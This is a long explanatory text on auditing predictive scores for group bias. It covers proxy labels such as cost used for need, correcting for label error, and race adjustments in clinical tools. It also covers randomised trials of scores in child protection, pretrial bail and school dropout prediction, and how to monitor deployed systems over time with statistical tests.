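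If a better label isn't available, an analyst can try to work backwards from the biased one. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, use a standard model for outcomes that a person either has or doesn't have. Let m be the share of people with the true outcome whom the label misses, and f the share of people without it whom the label wrongly marks as having it. Then:

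P(Y = 1 | X) = (1 − m) × P(T = 1 | X) + f × P(T = 0 | X)

Rearranging this gives the probability of the true outcome:

P(T = 1 | X) = [P(Y = 1 | X) − f] / (1 − f − m)

Suppose doctors diagnose 90% of diabetes cases in group A and 60% in group B, and never diagnose diabetes in someone who doesn't have it. If a person in A has an 18% predicted chance of a diagnosis and a person in B has a 12% chance, both have a 20% chance of diabetes. If the analyst wrongly assumes that doctors also find 90% of cases in B, the corrected estimate for the person in B is 13%, which is still too low. If the analyst assumes 40%, the estimate is 30%, and people in B rank ahead of people in A who are just as likely to be ill.

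These assumptions fit the recorded diagnoses equally well, so the analyst needs outside information to choose among them. A survey might show that 20% of group B has diabetes. If 12% have a diagnosis and every diagnosis is correct, doctors are finding 60% of cases. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues show that an analyst can also use people who certainly have the outcome, since any negative labels among them are misses, or people who certainly don't, since any positive labels among them are false positives.

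The method also assumes that the label is equally likely to miss anyone in the group who has the outcome. This is false for the insurer. If the true outcome is a need of 6 or more and the label is a cost of $6,000 or more, the label misses all 250 people in B with a need of 6 or 8 and none of the 50 with a need of 10. The correction would leave the 250 at zero and give the 50 a "probability" of 600%. The correction uses one pair of error rates for each group, so it can only rescale the group's scores and can't fix a wrong order within the group.

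Error rates can also change when a programme starts. Guerdan and colleagues reanalysed the use of cost as a proxy for medical need. They found that the proxy missed 39% of needy patients outside the care programme and wrongly marked 37% of the other patients there as needy. Among patients in the programme, those rates were 13% and 64%. Closer supervision probably raised participants' costs. An error rate estimated before a programme begins may therefore be wrong for the people who join it.

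The correction was tested on simulated data, for which the true outcomes were known. The table shows how accurately models trained on 60,000 people predicted the true outcome. All three models accounted for the effect of the intervention.

| Label's false positive rate | Share of true cases missed | No correction | Correction with estimated rates | Correction with true rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
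| 0% | 40% | 51% | 69% | 74% |
| 10% | 30% | 68% | 66% | 73% |
| 20% | 20% | 75% | 67% | 73% |
| 30% | 10% | 68% | 68% | 74% |
| 40% | 0% | 62% | 65% | 75% |

A model trained on the true outcomes reached 77%. Correction with the true rates worked well throughout, but correction with estimated rates clearly helped only when the errors were all of one kind. When both kinds of error were equally common, using estimated rates did considerably worse than no correction. This simulation exactly met the assumptions used to estimate the rates, so results on real data could easily be worse.

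### Limiting what a model learns from past judgements

In hiring and admissions, the only labels are often past decisions by people who may have been biased. Isley and colleagues replaced the text of applications with ratings, which they call *rubric embeddings*. These ratings limit how much of that bias a model can learn.

Researchers developed a rubric of 396 criteria with admissions staff, then measured how well another model could tell men's applications from women's, on a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. The model scored 99.6% with ordinary embeddings, 81.3% after the researchers removed signs of gender from the text, and 61.7% with the rubric ratings.

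The rubric can also make predictions more accurate. Suppose the admissions officers' true scores depend only on what the rubric covers. Then, among applicants with the same ratings, the rest of the text adds no information about the true score, and including it can only help a model predict the bias in the labels. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues made the same argument about extra inputs. In the admissions results, models that used the full text did predict the biased labels better and the original scores worse.

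Isley and colleagues then simulated admitting the top 20% of applicants. When they raised men's scores in the labels by 2.5 points and lowered women's by the same amount, the model with ordinary embeddings admitted almost no women. At every level of bias they tried, the rubric models admitted the class with the best gender balance and the highest original scores.

A rubric can't remove a bias that is tied to one of its criteria. In another simulation, the labels favoured applicants who had studied economics, business or engineering, most of whom were men. The rubric included the subject of study, so the model learned to favour those subjects too. The model still admitted a more balanced class than the ordinary model did, but the class's quality fell as the bias grew. A health rubric that included past spending would have the same weakness.

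### Changing the decision, or stopping

The insurer could keep its model and lower the cut-off for group B to $4,200. It would then admit everyone with a need of 6 or more in both groups, 300 people from each. But to choose that cut-off, it has to know that care costs 30% less in B for the same need, which it can't learn from the cost data alone. Openly treating the groups differently may also be illegal.

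*Ground(less) Truth*, by Guerdan and colleagues, recommends the "Oracle Test" for deciding whether a system is worth repairing. Staff imagine that the model predicts its label perfectly and ask what would still worry them. Better modelling can't resolve those concerns. If the organisation can't get a better label or otherwise make the decision safe, it should stop using the system, provided that the replacement is better. The replacement may also be biased, as Amsterdam's caseworkers were.

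### When race improves a prediction

Whether a model should use race as an input depends partly on whether the fault is in the label or the inputs. In the two-group example, adding group membership helps the insurer's model learn that care costs less in B, which makes the ranking worse. But if the label is sound and one of the inputs is less reliable for one group, adding race can help.

In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) studied family history of colorectal cancer in 77,836 adults from the southeastern United States. Black participants were less likely than white participants to report a family history (5.9% against 8.4%) and more likely to say they didn't know (7.2% against 4.4%), though a slightly larger share of them developed the cancer within ten years (1.5% against 1.3%). A reported family history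 was associated with 1.74 times the odds of cancer among white participants but made no clear difference among Black participants (odds ratio 0.98).

A model without race underestimated Black participants' risk of cancer. Zink and colleagues added race and allowed the effect of family history to differ between the groups, which improved calibration for both. Black people were 69.1% of the sample, and their share of the half with the highest predicted risk rose from 66.1% to 74.4%. Ranking barely improved, as the chance that the model ranked someone who developed cancer above someone who didn't rose from 60.6% to 61.3%.

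The researchers attribute much of this to poorer recording of family history, but missing records alone can't easily explain it. If family history raised risk equally in both groups and the records missed a third of the Black participants who had one, the odds ratio for those who did report it would still be about 1.7. Wrong reports or other differences between the groups must also matter. The case for including race doesn't depend on the exact cause, as long as the cancer records are sound. Zink and colleagues got similar results with other definitions of the outcome, but they warn that adding race may not help when a model predicts a biased label.

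### Removing race from medical tools

American medicine has been moving in the other direction. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of specialties and institutions have given up race-based tools. The best-known case is the equation that estimates kidney function from a blood test. The 2009 version raised the result by about 16% for Black patients. US patients can start building up waiting time for a transplant once their result falls to 20, so a Black patient with an unadjusted result of 20 would have got 23 and could not yet start. The Markup's *Is the patient Black?* (2025) describes how this delayed Black patients' access to transplants for years.

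After twelve health systems around Philadelphia adopted a kidney equation without race, 721 patients joined the transplant list or moved up it, according to AONL's *Health systems remove race from clinical algorithms*. Delco Today's *Regional Coalition of Health Systems Announces End of Race Adjustments* (2024) reports that 63 of them received a kidney during 2023. The total number of transplants did not necessarily rise by 63, because some of these patients might have received a kidney anyway. Since donor kidneys are scarce, other patients probably waited longer. The change made the order of the list fairer if the old adjustment had wrongly held Black patients back.

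The same health systems also removed race from a lung function test, a calculator for vaginal birth after a caesarean, and guidelines on anaemia in pregnancy. AONL reports that health leaders expected better treatment and fewer delayed diagnoses, but gives no results for these three changes.

The change was still incomplete in late 2026. McGovern (2026) reports in *From Equation to Equity* that health systems had adopted the 2021 kidney equation unevenly. In June, the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and US pharmacy organisations called for a nationwide switch to race-free estimates in decisions about medicines. The effects on prescribing could be mixed. A lower estimate of kidney function brings a patient closer to a transplant, but it can also lead a doctor to reduce the dose of a useful drug.

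Adjusting for race made Black patients look healthier in the kidney tool but raised their estimated risk in the cancer tool, so a general rule for or against using race would be wrong in one of these cases. For each tool, researchers should compare versions with and without race against a good measure of the disease, and consider what doctors will do with the result.

### What reviews find

Systematic reviews have not settled on one kind of repair. AHRQ's *Impact of Healthcare Algorithms on Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Health*, a review for a US government health agency, groups the methods researchers have tried into eight kinds. These include both removing race and adding it, using biological measures instead of race, adding other variables, and building separate models for Black and white patients. Only one of the eight, replacing the healthcare outcome, clearly changes the target.

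The way researchers test repairs also limits what the results can show. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan and colleagues point out that researchers typically add errors to data because the true outcomes are otherwise unknown, and often design those errors to highlight the problem their method solves. The tests of label correction and rubric embeddings both used artificial errors, so they show that a repair can work when its assumptions hold, but an organisation still has to find out whether those assumptions hold for its own data.

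### Checking the repair on a different outcome

An organisation can check a repair by comparing the gap between groups before and after it, using a reference outcome that the model was not retrained on. Suppose the insurer retrains its model on recorded illness. Under the old score, the least ill person admitted had a need of 6 in group A and 10 in group B. Under the new score, those needs are 6 and 8. A direct measure of need would show that the gap has halved, but a check against recorded illness would show no gap, because the new score predicts that label perfectly.

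The organisation should choose the reference outcome before retraining and hold some people's data out of training for the comparison. If the new label counts diagnoses, blood pressure readings are a better check than prescriptions, because prescriptions, like diagnoses, depend on seeing a doctor. Analysts then compare the old and new scores for the same number of places, looking at people near the cut-off in each group. Guerdan and colleagues recommend using several reference outcomes where possible. Good overall performance on all of them is encouraging, but analysts still need to compare the groups, because cost also predicts illness fairly well overall.

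The check needs enough people to detect a smaller gap than the original audit found. In the earlier example, an audit of 400 patients from A and 100 from B found a gap of one chronic condition near the cut-off. If the repair halves the gap, a second audit of the same size would give a 95% confidence interval of about −0.05 to 1.05 for the remaining gap, so the organisation could not tell whether it had removed all of the bias or hardly any.

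## Measuring what a deployed system does to people

A score can pass every check on stored data without helping anyone, so an organisation also has to find out whether it changes what staff decide and whether people end up better off.

An accurate score improves outcomes only if it changes what staff do and the change helps. Staff may ignore the score or already know what it predicts, and if they do act on it, the action may not work. Suppose a score changes the decision for 10% of people, and the new decision prevents a bad outcome for one in 20 of them. Bad outcomes then fall by only 0.5 percentage points. A more accurate model would reduce them further only if it changed more decisions, or changed decisions for people more likely to benefit.

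A successful intervention can make a model's predictions look less accurate. If a school tutors students whom a model labels as likely to drop out, and the tutoring helps them graduate, the labels will look wrong.

### Finding a fair comparison

To measure a system's effect, evaluators need to estimate what would have happened without it. Comparing outcomes before and after launch can be misleading, as the Camden trial showed. The table lists better study designs.

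| Design | When it is possible | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Randomise people or cases | Staff can see scores for some cases and not for others | Seeing some scores doesn't change how staff handle the other cases |
| Randomise staff or offices | There are many of them, and staff would carry lessons from one case to the next | Few people move between offices, and there are enough offices to make the two sets similar |
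| Stagger the roll-out | Different sites start at different times | Without the system, outcomes at early and late sites would have changed by the same amount |
| Compare people just above and below the cut-off | A fixed cut-off changes the decision, and nobody can adjust scores to cross it | Nothing else changes at the cut-off |
| Hold out a random group | The system is already in general use | The held-out group really does get usual practice |

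Suppose that in a staggered roll-out, one hospital starts using a score in January and another in July. By June, the death rate has fallen from 10% to 8% at the first hospital and from 10% to 9% at the second. The estimated effect is a fall of 1 percentage point, because the other point would probably have happened anyway. If the first hospital also hired more nurses in January, the estimate is wrong.

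Randomising cases is usually the most precise design, but staff may respond differently to a score they see every day than to one they see occasionally. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses data from a trial in Wisconsin to simulate how the estimated effect changes when the same scored cases go to different numbers of judges. A trial that gives every judge scores for half of their cases may therefore not show what would happen if judges had scores for every case.

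### Why group results need larger trials

To find out whether a system helps one group more than another, evaluators estimate its effect in each group and then test the difference between the two estimates. A significant effect in only one group doesn't show that the effects differ, because the other group may be too small for the same effect to reach significance.

Suppose a trial randomises N people, half to each arm, and the outcome has standard deviation σ. The standard errors are:

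Overall effect: 2σ / √N

Difference between the groups' effects: 2σ / √(N × s × (1 − s))

Here s is one group's share of the people in the trial. If the two groups are the same size, the standard error of the difference between their effects is twice that of the overall effect, so measuring the difference as precisely takes four times as many people. If one group makes up 3.6% of the sample, it takes about 29 times as many.

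Evaluators also have to choose between absolute and relative effects. If a programme cuts hospital admissions from 20% to 16% in one group and from 10% to 8% in another, admissions fall by a fifth in both groups, but the gap between the groups narrows from 10 percentage points to 8.

### A child protection score in Colorado

The strongest evidence that such a score can improve people's lives comes from a trial in a large Colorado county. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) studied teams of about five social workers who decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The teams have the time and staff to investigate about 30% of reports. The tool scores each child from 1 to 20 on the risk that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years, the same proxy label as in Allegheny County.

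Between November 2020 and March 2022, the trial randomly assigned 4,681 children, by household, to a treatment or control group. The teams could see scores only for the treatment group. Children who were reported again stayed in the same group, so a new report never gave the teams access to a control child's score. The teams consulted the score in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

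The researchers linked the children to hospital records from the whole state and counted six kinds of visit that can indicate maltreatment.

| Hospital visits | Average per child without the tool | Change with the tool | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent admissions | 0.543 | −13% | 0.11 |
| Injuries | 0.166 | −21% | 0.07 |
| Avoidable emergency visits | 0.137 | −12% | 0.34 |
| Exposure to drugs or alcohol | 0.079 | −44% | 0.06 |
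| Intentional injuries | 0.015 | −34% | 0.14 |
| Confirmed maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | 0.59 |

All six outcomes fell, though none fell by a statistically significant amount at the usual 5% level. An index that weights them equally fell by 0.05 standard deviations (P = 0.046). The researchers had registered the six outcomes in advance but not how they would combine them, and one alternative, a simple count of visits, gave P = 0.10. The study is also part of a research programme led partly by the tool's developer. The results are encouraging, but another trial should confirm them before anyone relies on the size of the effect.

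Hospital records were a much better outcome measure here than the tool's own label. The trial was too small to detect even a large change in removals. It also isn't clear whether a good tool should raise removals, by finding more children in danger, or lower them, by getting help to families earlier.

With the tool, the teams seem to have chosen better among children with similar scores. They did not investigate more families, or more of the children with high scores. Investigators, who did not see the scores, found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the teams had the tool and 6% when they didn't. Children whom the teams decided not to investigate also had somewhat less harm afterwards when the teams had the tool.

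The group results are much less certain. Without the tool, Hispanic children, girls and children from low-income families suffered significantly more harm than other children, and Black children appeared to as well. The tool seemed to narrow these gaps by 50% to 80%, but chance could explain all of this. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, which the researchers later traced to an error in how they used their statistics software.

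Only 170 of the children were Black. By the formula above, and assuming outcomes varied equally in both groups, the difference between the tool's effect on Black children and its effect on other children would have had to be about 0.31 standard deviations, or about six times the average effect, to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

The tool also seemed to change whom the teams investigated. Among children with below-median scores, teams without the tool were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than other children. Teams with the tool investigated both groups at similar rates. The size of this change is uncertain because some of the groups compared had as few as 23 children.

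### Pretrial scores shown to judges

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses a defendant's age and criminal history to predict whether they will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime before trial. A local formula turns the scores into a recommendation. In an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, from 2017 to 2019, the court saw the PSA in a random half of first hearings. The main decision was whether to release the defendant on a signature or require cash bail.

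It is hard to tell whether such decisions improved, because of selective labels. If a judge requires bail, nobody learns what the defendant would have done without it. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, show how randomisation helps. Let q be the share of defendants who would stay out of trouble if released on a signature. Some of them do get released, and the court's records show that they stayed out of trouble. The others get bail they didn't need, so:

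Share given unnecessary bail = q − share released who stay out of trouble

Nobody knows q, but randomisation makes it the same in both halves of the trial, apart from chance, so it cancels out when we compare them. If 50% of defendants are released and stay out of trouble when the judge doesn't see the scores, and 53% when the judge does, the scores have reduced unnecessary bail by 3 percentage points. This assumes that the scores affect defendants only through the judge's decision.

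In interim data on 1,891 first arrests, the judge's decision matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases when the judge had not seen it and 75.5% when the judge had. Showing the judge the scores did not significantly change the rate of unnecessary bail or the overall error rate, for all defendants together or for white, non-white, male or female defendants separately.

The final results, reported in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), were similar. Decisions moved modestly towards the recommendations. Among defendants with the second-highest score for new crime, the court released 45% on a signature when it had the PSA and 58% when it didn't. But 28% of all defendants whose PSA the court saw engaged in new criminal activity, compared with 27% of the others. That difference was not significant, nor were the differences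 in missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

Griffin and colleagues suggest two likely reasons. The scores distinguished poorly between defendants in Dane County, and bail itself seemed to deter misconduct in only about 5% of them. If the 5% estimate is right, even a perfect score could have achieved little, because changing the decision for 13% of a group would change misconduct by only about 0.65 percentage points.

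A larger trial in four Utah counties produced a clearer change in decisions. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses 9,855 first arrests, in which judges decided from paper files without a hearing. These judges were much harsher than the PSA. When the PSA recommended release without bail, they still required bail in about 80% of cases if they couldn't see the recommendation and 72% if they could. Overall, they released about 18% of defendants without bail when they had no PSA and 24% when they had one.

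The study's figures imply that about 16% of defendants were arrested again within two years when judges weren't shown the PSA and 17% when they were, a difference that chance could easily explain. Whether the PSA helped therefore depends largely on how bad it is to require bail. Imai and colleagues find that the worse someone considers requiring bail, the stronger the case for showing judges the PSA.

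They also argue that scores should reflect what would happen under each possible decision, which is much the same as the argument for ranking patients by expected benefit.

The limited effect on outcomes is consistent with *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026), a review of research on AI in criminal courts, which concludes that AI has had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

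A system can make accurate predictions for years without clear evidence that they help. Wisconsin, for example, has predicted since 2012 whether students in grades 5 to 8 will finish high school on time. The state labels each student low, moderate or high risk and recommends, but doesn't require, that schools help the high-risk students first.

*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) reports on about 215,000 students who had received a prediction in grade 8. The system clearly sorted students by risk. About 97% of those labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% at moderate risk and under 70% at high risk.

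To find out whether the labels helped, the researchers compared students just on either side of each cut-off. They estimated that a high-risk label instead of a moderate one raised the graduation rate by 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6), and that a moderate label instead of a low one raised it by 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). The labels may have helped a lot or not at all, because only 1,888 students were close enough to the first cut-off and 2,746 to the second to give precise estimates. The results were equally inconclusive for non-white students and for those who qualified for free or reduced-price school lunches.

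This design also measures the effect of the label, not of the whole system. If a school tutors a student just inside the high-risk group instead of one just outside it, the comparison shows a benefit even though the total amount of help is the same.

Trials that randomise whole schools avoid this problem. Perdomo and colleagues describe one that assigned about half of 73 schools to adopt a warning system. After a year, those schools had slightly less chronic absence but no detectable change in suspensions or low grades.

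The scores also understated everyone's chance of graduating, but by more for white students. Among students whose real chance was 80%, white students had a predicted chance of about 35% and non-white students about 60%. A school that helped the students with the lowest predictions first would choose white students ahead of non-white students who were just as likely to drop out. An auditor who compared only the size of the errors would have concluded that the system worked better for non-white students. The study could not establish whether these errors widened the gap in graduation rates.

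Perdomo and colleagues argue that the state could choose students just as well using only information about their schools and districts. Five schools account for 10% of Wisconsin's dropouts, so finding the students who need help may be less of a problem than paying for the help.

### Sepsis alerts and language models

Some deployed systems fail even at prediction. Epic, a maker of hospital record software, sells a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model had looked good in Epic's own tests, but when Wong and colleagues tested it independently in 2021, it missed 67% of sepsis cases and raised alerts for 18% of patients (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026, *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*).

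Suppose 7 of 100 patients on a ward develop sepsis. The model would raise 18 alerts and catch about two of the seven cases, so about 16 alerts would be false. Doctors who see that many false alarms may start to ignore all alerts.

These figures describe all patients together, so a hospital would also need to check whether the model misses more cases in some groups. A more accurate version might not save lives if doctors had already started treating most of the patients it identified before the alerts appeared. A hospital could test whether the alerts save lives by showing them for a random half of patients and comparing death rates between the two halves.

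Few evaluations of language models have measured how the models affect people. Mondal and Bhardwaj examined 28 cases of AI in use, many of them involving generative AI, and found that strong benchmark results often did not carry over into practice. They recommend measuring how much a tool changes people's ability to reach their goals, including after they stop using it. One version of their measure compares people before and after they start using the tool, so ordinary improvement could look like a benefit of the tool. Their alternative compares people with what they could have done at that time without help, which is safer if evaluators randomise who gets the tool.

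Ben-Michael and colleagues found a way to test a language model's decisions without applying them to anyone. They gave Llama 3 the information that the PSA uses about each Dane County defendant and asked it to choose between release and bail. They then used the trial's records to calculate the best and worst results its choices could have had. Llama 3 would have required bail unnecessarily more often than the judge did, overall and in every group they examined. Llama 3 is now old, and the judge had more information than it did, so this result is weak evidence about current models. But researchers can use the same records to test newer ones.

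### When staff override a score

Staff in all these settings could disagree with the score, and their choices can create a bias or correct one. Suppose a tool recommends release for 100 defendants in each of two groups, and judges overrule it for 20 in the first group and 40 in the second. The judges then release 80 people in the first group and 60 in the second, but an audit of the recommendations alone would not detect this difference. Grimon and Mills cite earlier research in which people overrode algorithms in ways that reinforced existing biases.

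Counting overrides is not enough to measure how a score changes decisions, because staff would sometimes have disagreed with the score without seeing it. In the Dane County trial, researchers calculated the PSA for every case but hid the results from the judge in half of them. The judge disagreed with about 30% of the recommendations when they were hidden, and showing them reduced this to about 25%. The overrides that remained were not clearly better than the judge's unaided decisions.

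Evaluators also need to choose the right standard for judging overrides. Staff may disagree with a score because they care about something the label leaves out. Guerdan and colleagues point out that researchers often compare human and algorithmic decisions by their accuracy on the recorded label. By that standard, a doctor's decision to give a place to a very ill patient with low predicted costs counts as a mistake.

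In Colorado, social workers using the score seemed to do better than either social workers or the score alone. Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the county had relied only on the score and investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. The county would have investigated Hispanic and low-income children more often than social workers did without the tool. Even on assumptions that favoured the algorithm, these children would not have been clearly safer than they were when social workers used the tool.

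The tool's design may have helped, because the score summarised a family's history but left out the new allegation, so social workers knew what they had to add. Their notes suggest that having the score led them to discuss family structure and recent changes more often. Most of the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where social workers expressed uncertainty in their notes. By contrast, the doctors in the 2019 hospital study corrected little of the bias in their score, so an organisation can't assume that human review will protect people.

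### Is it fair to randomise?

People may reasonably object to a trial that randomly decides who gets help or whose case involves an untested score. The objection is especially serious in child protection and criminal justice, where people can lose their children or their freedom. They also often can't refuse to take part. For example, many families in the Colorado county never learn that someone has reported them.

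One reply is that places are often scarce, so some people will miss out with or without a trial. *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (2025) describes a trial in Johnson County that randomly assigned people to an outreach or a control group. A crisis team then offered outreach to 100 people at high, medium or low predicted risk of returning to jail, without knowing anyone's risk level. This design can show which risk group benefits most, which the county would need to know to use its places well. Even when places are scarce, though, a lottery should give people a better chance if they clearly need help more than others.

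Another reply is that nobody knows in advance which half of a trial will be better off. The PSA seemed promising, but in Dane County it neither measurably helped nor harmed defendants. A trial of a score is also easier to defend than a trial of the help itself, because a person still decides every case. During the Colorado trial, the law still required social workers to investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse, whatever the child's score. Randomising is harder to justify once there is good evidence that a system works, or that it harms one group.

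An organisation that refuses to randomise usually gives the system to everyone, which exposes more people to it and makes its effects harder to measure. Dane County did this after its randomised trial. *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019) announced that every eligible defendant in custody would have a PSA from January 2020. The trial's results came four years later. The county could have kept measuring the effect in the meantime by withholding the PSA from a small random share of hearings.

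## Monitoring by group over time

An audit or trial measures how a system performs during the study period. Afterwards the mix of patients changes, doctors record illnesses differently and suppliers update their models, so a score that treated two groups alike at launch may not do so two years later. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found monitoring plans for only 9% of the AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. The paper adds that most checks are occasional and manual and measure only average performance, which can hide a decline in one group.

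### A monitoring plan

The table shows what a plan might contain for a care programme like the insurer's in the earlier example. The thresholds are only illustrations. An organisation should set its own before launch, because people are tempted to excuse a gap once it has appeared.

| Part of the plan | What it might say |
|---|---|
| What to log | Each person's group, inputs, score, model version and cut-off, what staff decided and why, what help the person received, and what happened next. This includes people the programme turned away. |
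| Reference outcomes | Hospital admissions for everyone, plus blood pressure and blood tests for a random sample of each group |
| How often to check | Monthly for selection rates, take-up and missing data, quarterly for outcomes, yearly for a full audit |
| What triggers action | Investigate if sensitivity differs between groups by more than 5 percentage points. Suspend the score if it differs by more than 10, or after serious harm. |
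| Who can stop the system | The medical director, who does not run the programme. Staff then go back to doctors' referrals. |

Dolin and colleagues recommend deciding in advance how large a drop in performance is acceptable, then testing whether the actual drop exceeds it. The same approach works for gaps between groups. A gap of half a point can be statistically significant in a very large programme even if it is too small to matter, while a gap of 15 points may not be significant in a small one. The plan therefore also needs a rule for small groups, such as reviewing individual cases by hand.

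The person who can stop the system should not depend on its success for their budget or reputation.

### When help hides the risk

Organisations are most likely to forget to log the help each person received. Suppose everyone a score flags has a 40% risk of hospital admission, and a programme halves that risk for those it reaches. It reaches 80% of flagged people in group A but only 40% in group B.

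| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without help | 40% | 40% |
| Risk with help | 20% | 20% |
| Share who get help | 80% | 40% |
| Observed admissions | 24% | 32% |

The score is fair, and the programme needs to reach more people in B, but an auditor who saw only the last row would wrongly conclude that people in B have to be sicker to get flagged. Conversely, if flagged people in B had a risk of only 30% without help, the score would be biased but would look fair, because both groups would have an observed rate of 24%.

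One remedy is to look only at flagged people who got no help. This works if help was given at random, but nurses may have tried hardest to reach the sickest patients. Analysts can correct for that by weighting, provided the records include the factors that guided the nurses' choices. If patients of a certain kind have a 75% chance of getting help, each one who gets none counts four times.

Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025) point out in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* that weighting fails when a fixed rule decides who gets help. For example, some hospitals give extra follow-up to every patient who scores above 10 on the LACE index, a measure of readmission risk, so there are no untreated patients above the cut-off to weight.

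If an earlier trial has measured the programme's effect, analysts can adjust for it directly:

Risk without help = observed rate / (1 − share helped × relative reduction in risk)

This gives 24% / (1 − 0.8 × 0.5) = 40% for A and 32% / (1 − 0.4 × 0.5) = 40% for B. The calculation assumes that help works equally well in both groups and that those who got it were typical of everyone flagged.

Using a held-out group requires fewer assumptions. The organisation randomly selects a small share of flagged people in each group, gives them usual care and compares outcomes between the groups. With 100 held-out people per group and a true risk of 40% in both, the margin of error on the difference between two groups would be about 14 percentage points. Pausing the whole programme would provide more data, but Chen and colleagues note that it would leave the programme's staff without work.

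### Getting more from trial data

In a randomised trial of a programme, evaluators can use the control group to check how well a model predicts what happens without the programme. Using only that group wastes the data on people who received the programme. Chen and colleagues developed a method that uses both groups.

The method uses the control group to estimate each treated patient's chance of having the outcome without treatment. A patient with a 30% chance counts as 0.3 of a person with the outcome and 0.7 of a person without it. A second calculation starts from each treated patient's actual outcome and removes the estimated effect of treatment. If a phone call lowers a patient's chance of readmission by 10 percentage points and she stays out of hospital, she counts as 0.1 of a readmitted patient and 0.9 of one who stayed out. The method averages the two results, then combines that average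 with the result from the control group.

They tested this on a trial at Michigan Medicine, an academic medical centre, which randomly assigned 1,518 patients either to get check-in calls after leaving hospital or to get none. The centre wanted to know whether a newer model from Epic ranked patients by risk better than LACE. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the usual analysis, which uses only the control group, needed more than 1,000 trial patients, 423 of them controls. The new method needed about 200. Averaging the results from the two groups needed almost 500 and can favour the wrong model, because treatment changes who has the outcome.

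The method requires random assignment and good estimates of risk and treatment effects. Those estimates are harder to get for a small group of patients, so the method may help less in comparing groups than it did in comparing Epic with LACE.

### How many people a check needs

Suppose the score identifies 80% of people with high need in group A and 70% in group B. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference with a test at the 5% level, the number of people with high need in each group must be about:

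n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01 ≈ 290

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two sensitivities, 1.96 sets the rate of false alarms, and 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real gap. If 15% of people have high need, each group's sample must include about 1,900 people to contain 290 with high need. The organisation has to know the true outcome for everyone in both samples, including people it didn't select.

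Detecting smaller gaps requires far more data. Distinguishing 80% from 75% requires about 1,090 people with high need in each group, or about 7,300 people per group in total.

The smaller group usually limits how soon a clinic can detect a difference. If a clinic sees 60 people with high need from group B each year, it would take almost five years to reach 290. More data on group A would lower the number needed from B, but never below about 165. The clinic could also combine its data with other clinics' data, or compare the groups' average blood pressure at the same score, since a measurement on a scale often carries more information than a yes or no.

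### Checking repeatedly without false alarms

Even if nothing is wrong, an organisation that tests each month's new data at the 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95¹²), and staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

A *sequential test* lets analysts check the results as often as they like. Suppose the score should identify 80% of people with high need in group B, and the organisation wants to know if that falls to 70%. The analysts start with the number 1 and update it each time they learn that someone in the group had high need. If the score identified that person, they multiply the number by 0.70/0.80, or 0.875. If it missed the person, they multiply by 0.30/0.20, or 1.5. The result is the probability of the data if the rate is 70%, divided by their probability if it is 80%.

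The analysts raise an alarm if the number ever reaches 20. If sensitivity is really 80% and the cases are independent, the chance of an alarm is at most 1 in 20, however long they keep monitoring. If sensitivity is really 70%, the alarm comes after an average of about 110 people with high need, or about 40 if it is 60%.

This version is slow to notice a decline that starts late. After 200 people with high need, 40 of whom the score missed, the number would be about 0.006, and it would take many more misses to raise it to 20. A *cumulative sum chart*, or CUSUM, solves this by resetting the number to 1 whenever it falls lower. A CUSUM will eventually give a false alarm, so analysts choose the alarm level based on how often they can accept one.

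Monitoring several groups again raises the chance of a false alarm, because two measures in each of five groups give ten chances for one. For the version without resets, raising the alarm level from 20 to 200 keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5% but delays detection of real declines. Dolin and colleagues point to newer methods that instead limit the share of alarms that are false.

### Finding out what changed

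After an alarm, analysts have to find the cause, because each one calls for a different response.

| What changed | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The population | More young people join the programme | Compare each group's inputs with those at launch |
| The label's meaning | New guidelines change which patients doctors diagnose | Compare the label with a reference outcome measured the same way throughout |
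| The model | The supplier installs an update | Run the current model on a fixed set of old cases |
| The effect of the programme | Flagged patients stay out of hospital because they got help | Compare them with a held-out group |

Statisticians call a change in the inputs alone *covariate shift*, and a change in how the inputs relate to the label *concept drift*. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) also separates changes that come from outside, such as an ageing population, from those a model causes. For instance, a model that helps prevent readmissions changes the relationship between patients' records and their chance of returning to hospital.

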